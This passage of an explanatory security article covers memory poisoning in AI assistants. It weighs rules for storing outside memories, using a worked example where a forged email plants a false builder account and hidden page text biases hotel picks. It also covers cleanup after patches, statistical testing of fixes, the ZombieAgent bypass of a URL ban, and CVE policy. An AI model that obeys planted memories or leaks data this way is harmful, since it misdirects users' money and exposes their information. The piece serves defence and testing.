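| 5 | The grant application closes on the 30th | Shared file | Genuine |
| 6 | She prefers trains for short trips | Inferred from booking emails | Genuine |
| 7 | She likes short answers | Import from another assistant | Genuine |
| 8 | A museum in Porto closes on Mondays | Web page | Genuine |
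| 9 | Her builder has a new bank account | Forged email | Poisoned |
| 10 | She trusts a certain site for hotels | Hidden text on a web page | Poisoned |

Suppose the labels are correct and the user approves every genuine entry when the assistant asks. Under the label rule, outside memories can inform answers, but they can't supply payment details, influence recommendations or change how the assistant behaves.

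| Rule | Genuine memories kept | Genuine memories lost | Poisoned memories stored | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Block all outside writes | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirm outside writes | 8 | 0 | 0 if she spots both, 2 if she spots neither | 7 |
| Store with a label | 8, of which 2 have limited use | 0 | 2, both with limited use | 0 |

The block stops both attacks but also keeps the assistant from saving most of the genuine memories. If it covered whole conversations, the assistant could also fail to save the nut allergy, because Hannah might mention it after asking the assistant to read a recipe page.

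Confirmation is the best rule if Hannah reads every question carefully. But if she approved bad entries at the same rate that Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, she would answer seven questions and still let through an average of 2 × 0.864 ≈ 1.7 of the two poisoned memories.

Labelling keeps every memory but limits how the software can use those from outside sources. The software won't send money to the builder's supposed new account, and it ignores the hotel site when Hannah asks for suggestions. It also ignores her preference for trains and the imported request for short answers, at least until she confirms them.

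Two poisoned memories in ten is far more than most people are likely to encounter. In a week with no attacks, the block would still cost Hannah five useful memories. Suppose each one costs her a minute, because she has to look something up or repeat it. Suppose also that one poisoned text would reach her memory every 200 weeks, and that it would change the assistant's behaviour 60% of the time, as in the GhostWriter tests. The block is then worthwhile only if a successful attack costs her more than:

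5 minutes ÷ (0.6 ÷ 200) ≈ 1,667 minutes, or about 28 hours

Paying a thief instead of her builder could easily cause a loss that large, but a biased hotel suggestion almost certainly wouldn't. It therefore makes sense for her to restrict the few memories that could cause a serious loss and leave the museum's opening days unrestricted. If a poisoned text would get through every ten weeks instead, the threshold falls to about 83 minutes, and a complete block starts to look reasonable.

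### Who bears the cost, and what should the defaults be?

The right default depends on how likely an attack is, how much damage it could do and who would bear it. These defaults seem sensible for three kinds of user.

| User | Ordinary facts from outside | Instructions from outside | Contacts and payment details | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Look up again where possible, otherwise save with a label | Refuse | Ask, showing the old and new details | Allow after the user reviews the list |
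| Business | Save with a label, within the administrator's policy | Refuse | Check against company records | Administrator decides |
| High-risk user | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, and let the user type what she needs |

Consumers lose convenience if the vendor is too strict, and they have no security team or staff directory to help them if it is too lenient. The vendor has more reason to be lenient, because an easy import brings in new customers while most of the harm from a planted entry falls on the customer. Google's choice to leave Personal Intelligence off until the user picks the apps is therefore a good one, but it controls only what Gemini may read. Users would also need a separate setting for what it may remember from those apps.

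In a business, restricting memory makes the assistant less convenient for the employee, but the employer usually pays for a misdirected invoice. Vendors are already more cautious with business accounts. Google doesn't offer Personal Intelligence to business, enterprise or education accounts. OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces for regulated industries, although administrators can enable it for chosen roles. OpenAI's contract for protecting health data doesn't cover the feature, so the default seems mainly intended to protect privacy, but it also reduces the opportunities for memory poisoning.

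Most offices would lose a lot by turning memory off altogether, because much of what employees need to remember comes from other people. OpenAI's project-only memory is a useful compromise. Chats in one project can't draw on conversations elsewhere, so a false supplier address planted in one project shouldn't affect another. Even within a project, businesses shouldn't trust every internal email, because an attacker may be a contractor or have taken over a colleague's account.

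Journalists, senior executives and people who approve payments have more reason to accept a complete block. They are more attractive targets, and typing a few facts by hand is a small burden compared with a leaked source or a stolen payment. Lockdown Mode would be an obvious place for this setting, but OpenAI has not changed how memory works in that mode.

For now, these users can open unfamiliar files and emails in ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't create or update memories. Before starting one, they can choose whether it uses their existing memories. They have to remember to use a temporary chat each time, and if they save it afterwards, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT may use for memory.

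## After a patch, how are old poisoned memories removed and the fix checked?

Blocking outside writes does not remove memories that were poisoned earlier. The block acts only when the assistant tries to save something, so the software keeps loading old entries into new conversations. If Hannah's assistant saved the forged bank account in June and the vendor fixed the flaw in September, the account number is still there in October. The vendor also has to remove these earlier memories, but no vendor in the reported cases appears to have announced a search for them.

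### Finding and removing what got in

Clean-up is fairly simple if the software recorded when it wrote each entry, by which route, and from which documents or earlier entries.

If the flaw let shared files write to memory, the vendor selects every entry that came from a shared file between the day the flaw appeared and the day the fix reached all users. Starting from the date of the researcher's report is too late, because an attacker may have found the flaw earlier. The day the fix is first released may be too early to stop, since some users may not have it yet. OpenAI, for example, began one fix with 1% of its users.

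The vendor then has to find everything the assistant built on those entries, including summaries and learned procedures:

D₀ = the entries written through the flawed route

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ plus every entry with at least one source in Dₖ

The software repeats the second line until the set stops growing. In Hannah's case, D₀ contains the false account number. D₁ adds a saved procedure for paying the builder's invoices and a monthly summary that mentions the number. D₂ adds a note, written after the procedure ran, that the account details are correct. If the vendor deleted only the original entry, the note marking the false number as correct would remain.

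Cleanup may need to extend beyond the memory store. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), OWASP, a nonprofit that lists common software risks, notes that the malicious package in Cisco's attack on Claude Code also changed the settings for hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically. Emptying only the memory files would have left the attacker's settings in place.

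Many of the selected entries will be genuine, so the vendor should quarantine them all before deleting any, which keeps a copy for the user and for investigators. If a summary draws on sources both inside and outside the selected set, the software can rebuild it from those outside.

The vendor should then show the user each doubtful entry with its source, its date and anything the assistant did with it. Hannah needs to know whether she has already paid the wrong account, because deleting the number won't recover the money.

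Deleting the poisoned memory is enough if the attack only added something. If the forged email replaced the builder's real account number, deletion leaves Hannah with no account number, and the vendor has to restore the earlier version. Restoring is also the only remedy for an attack that removes memories, which Rehberger showed was possible in ChatGPT in 2024. Returning the whole store to an earlier snapshot is simpler than restoring single entries, but it discards every genuine memory saved since then.

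A deleted memory can also come back if its source remains. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, along with any copies in files and connected apps. If a user turns memory off and back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in their history. An old chat containing a poisoned file could produce the same false memory again, unless the fix also covers background synthesis, which creates memories from past chats. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option doesn't prevent the memory from returning, because it leaves the source in place.

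### Which vendors keep a history?

Microsoft gives organisations the most tools for investigating and removing poisoned memories. According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an event to the organisation's audit log when a memory changes. Security staff can combine these events with their other records to find, for example, employees whose Copilot memory changed just after they clicked a suspicious link. They can also search for and remove AI-related data with eDiscovery, a tool for finding emails and documents for investigations.

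One goal Microsoft describes is a complete trace from the source material to the memory to its effect on later conversations. For now, the log shows when a memory changed, but staff may have to work out the source themselves. Microsoft's search for suspicious links covers at most 30 days of raw data, so it can't show where an older memory came from.

ChatGPT's older list of saved memories has a version history on some plans and platforms, but OpenAI doesn't promise that users can recover a deleted memory from it. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. ZombieAgent took 81 days to fix, so the logs could have expired before anyone began a clean-up.

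Claude and Gemini don't appear to offer a comparable history. But Claude users can export their memory, and a copy exported before an attack could serve as a makeshift backup.

### What if nobody recorded the origin?

If the software didn't record where memories came from, the vendor can't list the ones that came from outside sources or trace what the assistant derived from them. The vendor also can't count the victims or tell a user which document was responsible.

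Old chats may help trace some saved memories to their source. If the vendor knows when the assistant saved an entry, it can check whether a file or web page was already in that conversation. This check can show that outside text was present, but not that the entry came from it. The check also fails if the user deleted the chat, because ChatGPT stores memories separately and deleting a chat doesn't remove them.

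To remove the remaining entries, the vendor can reset everyone's memory, scan for suspicious text or ask users to review their own lists. Suppose a million users have 50 memories each, and 1,000 of those 50 million entries are poisoned. For the scan, the table uses the rates of PromptArmor, the best detector in tests by Dash and colleagues. For the review, it assumes one user in five opens the list and half of those recognise the bad entry.

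| Choice | Poisoned entries found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reset everyone | 1,000 | 49,999,000 genuine memories lost |
| Scan | About 677 | About 500,000 genuine memories flagged |
| User review | 100 | 200,000 people read 50 entries each, and 900 poisoned entries remain |

Only a reset removes everything, provided the assistant doesn't rebuild the same memories from old chats. Accidental losses suggest how users would react. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* quotes a user whose whole list went blank while ChatGPT was saving a recipe. In *Request to Restore Lost Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone who had built up memories over a year compares losing them to losing a beloved relative. OpenAI's support staff suggested sharing the information again. A planned reset with a warning and a chance to export would shock users less, but they would still have to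 start over.

The scan would probably perform worse in practice than in the table, because PromptArmor's rates are for incoming text and stored entries have often lost the telltale phrases. A targeted search is more promising when the vendor knows what the attacker wanted to plant. For instance, Microsoft's 50 promotional prompts name the companies they promote, so a vendor could search for entries that call one of those companies a trusted source.

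So far, vendors have mostly left cleanup to users. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft told people to delete unfamiliar memories and to consider a reset if they had clicked questionable links. It also suggested asking the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation. But Microsoft conceded in the same post that users who suspect a problem may not know how to check for it or fix it.

A reasonable compromise is to run the targeted search and quarantine every payment detail, contact and health entry of unknown origin until the user confirms it. That would cover the most dangerous memories without erasing harmless ones, such as restaurant preferences. A full reset makes sense only if the vendor has evidence that an attack reached a large share of its users.

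### How should a vendor test the fix?

The vendor should first run the reported attack on both the old version and the new one. If the attack no longer works on the old version, its failure on the new one doesn't show that the patch works. The wording of Rehberger's SpAIware page stopped working in July 2024, but the leak wasn't fixed until September. The vendor should also check that the assistant still saves what a user asks it to, because a fix that broke memory would pass every attack test.

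The next step is to change one feature of the attack at a time, then several together. Earlier cases suggest what to vary.

| Feature | Variants to try | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input type | Image, file, email, web page, pre-filled link, import | OpenAI's block covered connectors but not shared files |
| Order of tools | Connector before memory, memory before connector | Radware found that ChatGPT blocked only one order |
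| Delay | Same reply, next reply, next session, after background synthesis | Gemini's protection ended before the user's next message |
| Wording | Command, routine update, plain false fact | GPT-5.4 resisted simple commands but stored 96.4% of MemGhost's false memories |

Each attempt needs to be checked, as in MPBench, for both whether the entry reached memory and whether it changed the assistant's behaviour in a later session. A vendor that checks only behaviour can miss a stored entry that the test question didn't retrieve, while checking only storage doesn't show whether the entry does any harm. The vendor can inspect the memory store directly, but an outside tester has to rely on a memory page that may be incomplete.

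The later session shouldn't come too soon. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia warns that a test "in one sitting" reveals little about an assistant with weeks of accumulated memory. Each attempt should also start from the same saved state, so that leftovers from one test don't affect the next.

### What do 300 failed attacks show?

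If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that 300 failures leave plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 attempts all fail, the attack's success rate is likely below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of failed attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. Even a success rate just under 1% could poison many users' memories if the malicious page is popular.

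The attempts also have to be independent, and the value of repeating one depends on the kind of fix. A model may reject an emailed instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so repeating the same attack is informative. A software rule that blocks every memory write after a file upload works the same way each time, so 300 identical uploads show little more than one. The vendor learns more about such a rule by trying 300 different routes to a memory write.

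The 1% limit applies to the tested mix as a whole. With 300 attempts spread evenly over six input types, each type gets 50, and 50 failed attacks show only that the success rate for that type is below about 5.8%. An attack that works on 5% of images would have a 7.7% chance of failing all 50 times and being missed. The table above gives 6 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations, so establishing a 1% limit for each would take 43,200 attempts, or 300 per combination. A vendor can automate that many, but an outside researcher with a few accounts can't.

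These figures cover only the attacks that were tried. An attacker doesn't choose at random from the vendor's list and will keep using the one version that works, so the vendor should treat a single success in 300 as a failed test, even though the measured rate is only 0.3%.

### ShadowLeak's return as ZombieAgent

OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak, an earlier attack that Radware discovered, shows how a patch can stop the reported attack but miss a close variant. ShadowLeak made ChatGPT append the user's data to an attacker's web address, and OpenAI responded by banning altered addresses. Replays of ShadowLeak would then have failed every time, so running more of them would not have revealed the variant.

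ZombieAgent got around the new ban by using ready-made addresses, which Radware numbered by position to keep the letters in order. ChatGPT leaked the data through its choice of addresses without violating the ban.

OpenAI had a good chance to foresee this, because Tenable had reported a letter-by-letter leak through Bing's links in December 2024, more than nine months before Radware's report. A test set that paired every past trick with every new fix would probably have included it.

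Reported successes need as much scrutiny as reported failures. Radware told OpenAI that an improved version of its attack worked 100% of the time, but its timeline doesn't give the number of attempts. Ten successes in ten attempts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above about 74%.

### What can outsiders verify?

Researchers can check a fix more easily in software that runs on a user's own computer than in a hosted service such as ChatGPT. Claude Code has version numbers, so anyone with copies of version 2.1.50 and an earlier one can compare them. The vendor of a hosted service replaces the old version for everyone, sometimes gradually and without an announcement.

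One successful attack is enough for an outsider to show that a hosted fix fails, but showing that it works is much harder. A failed attack might mean that the vendor closed the flaw, that a model update made the old wording less effective, or that the tester's account received a different version. Tests from several accounts on several dates help, as do dated records of each attempt. The vendor could resolve most of the doubt with a short advisory that describes the change, gives the date it reached all users and states whether anyone checked existing memories.

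### Attack classes and CVE numbers

Two public classifications cover memory poisoning. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US nonprofit's regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as "Memory" (AML.T0080.000) under AI Agent Context Poisoning. The July 2026 edition rates it "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized". This is consistent with Microsoft's study, which found real attempts but didn't show how many assistants stored the entries.

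OWASP lists memory poisoning as ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, in its top ten risks for AI agents, and lists prompt injection separately as LLM01 in its top ten for language models. According to Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), recovery from poisoned memory requires an audit, a purge and a return to a snapshot. Vectorize sells memory software, but these steps fit the clean-up problem well.

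These classes describe a kind of attack, so they can't show whether a particular product is still vulnerable. A CVE number is meant for that, because it identifies one flaw in a public catalogue. Authorised organisations, including many vendors, assign the numbers.

OpenAI is one of them, but its policy probably excludes most memory flaws. It generally does not reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, and it treats model-safety problems such as jailbreaks as out of scope (OpenAI, 2025). CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* shows two records for OpenAI products, one about a fake full-screen window and one about how ChatGPT displayed images. Both affect hosted services, but neither concerns memory. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gained the same authority on 28 July 2026. Microsoft's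 account of memory security credits three researchers for the cases behind it but gives no CVE numbers.

OpenAI's reluctance fits poorly with the current rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid refusing a CVE number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. They also recommend assigning one when people other than the vendor need to act, which is the case if users have to check their memories. If a flaw is public and the vendor declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have someone else assign the number. MITRE does this as a last resort for vendors it oversees.

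The rules would still leave many memory attacks without a CVE number. The CVE Program advises against counting a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, so a new wording that gets past a filter usually wouldn't qualify. A gap in a fixed software rule is more likely to qualify, and the rules allow a separate number for an incomplete fix, so ZombieAgent could arguably have received one.

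A public record would also help with the clean-up, because it can list the dates when a product was affected as well as the versions. If it gave the weeks when ChatGPT was open to outside writes, users could start with the memories saved in those weeks and anything built on them.
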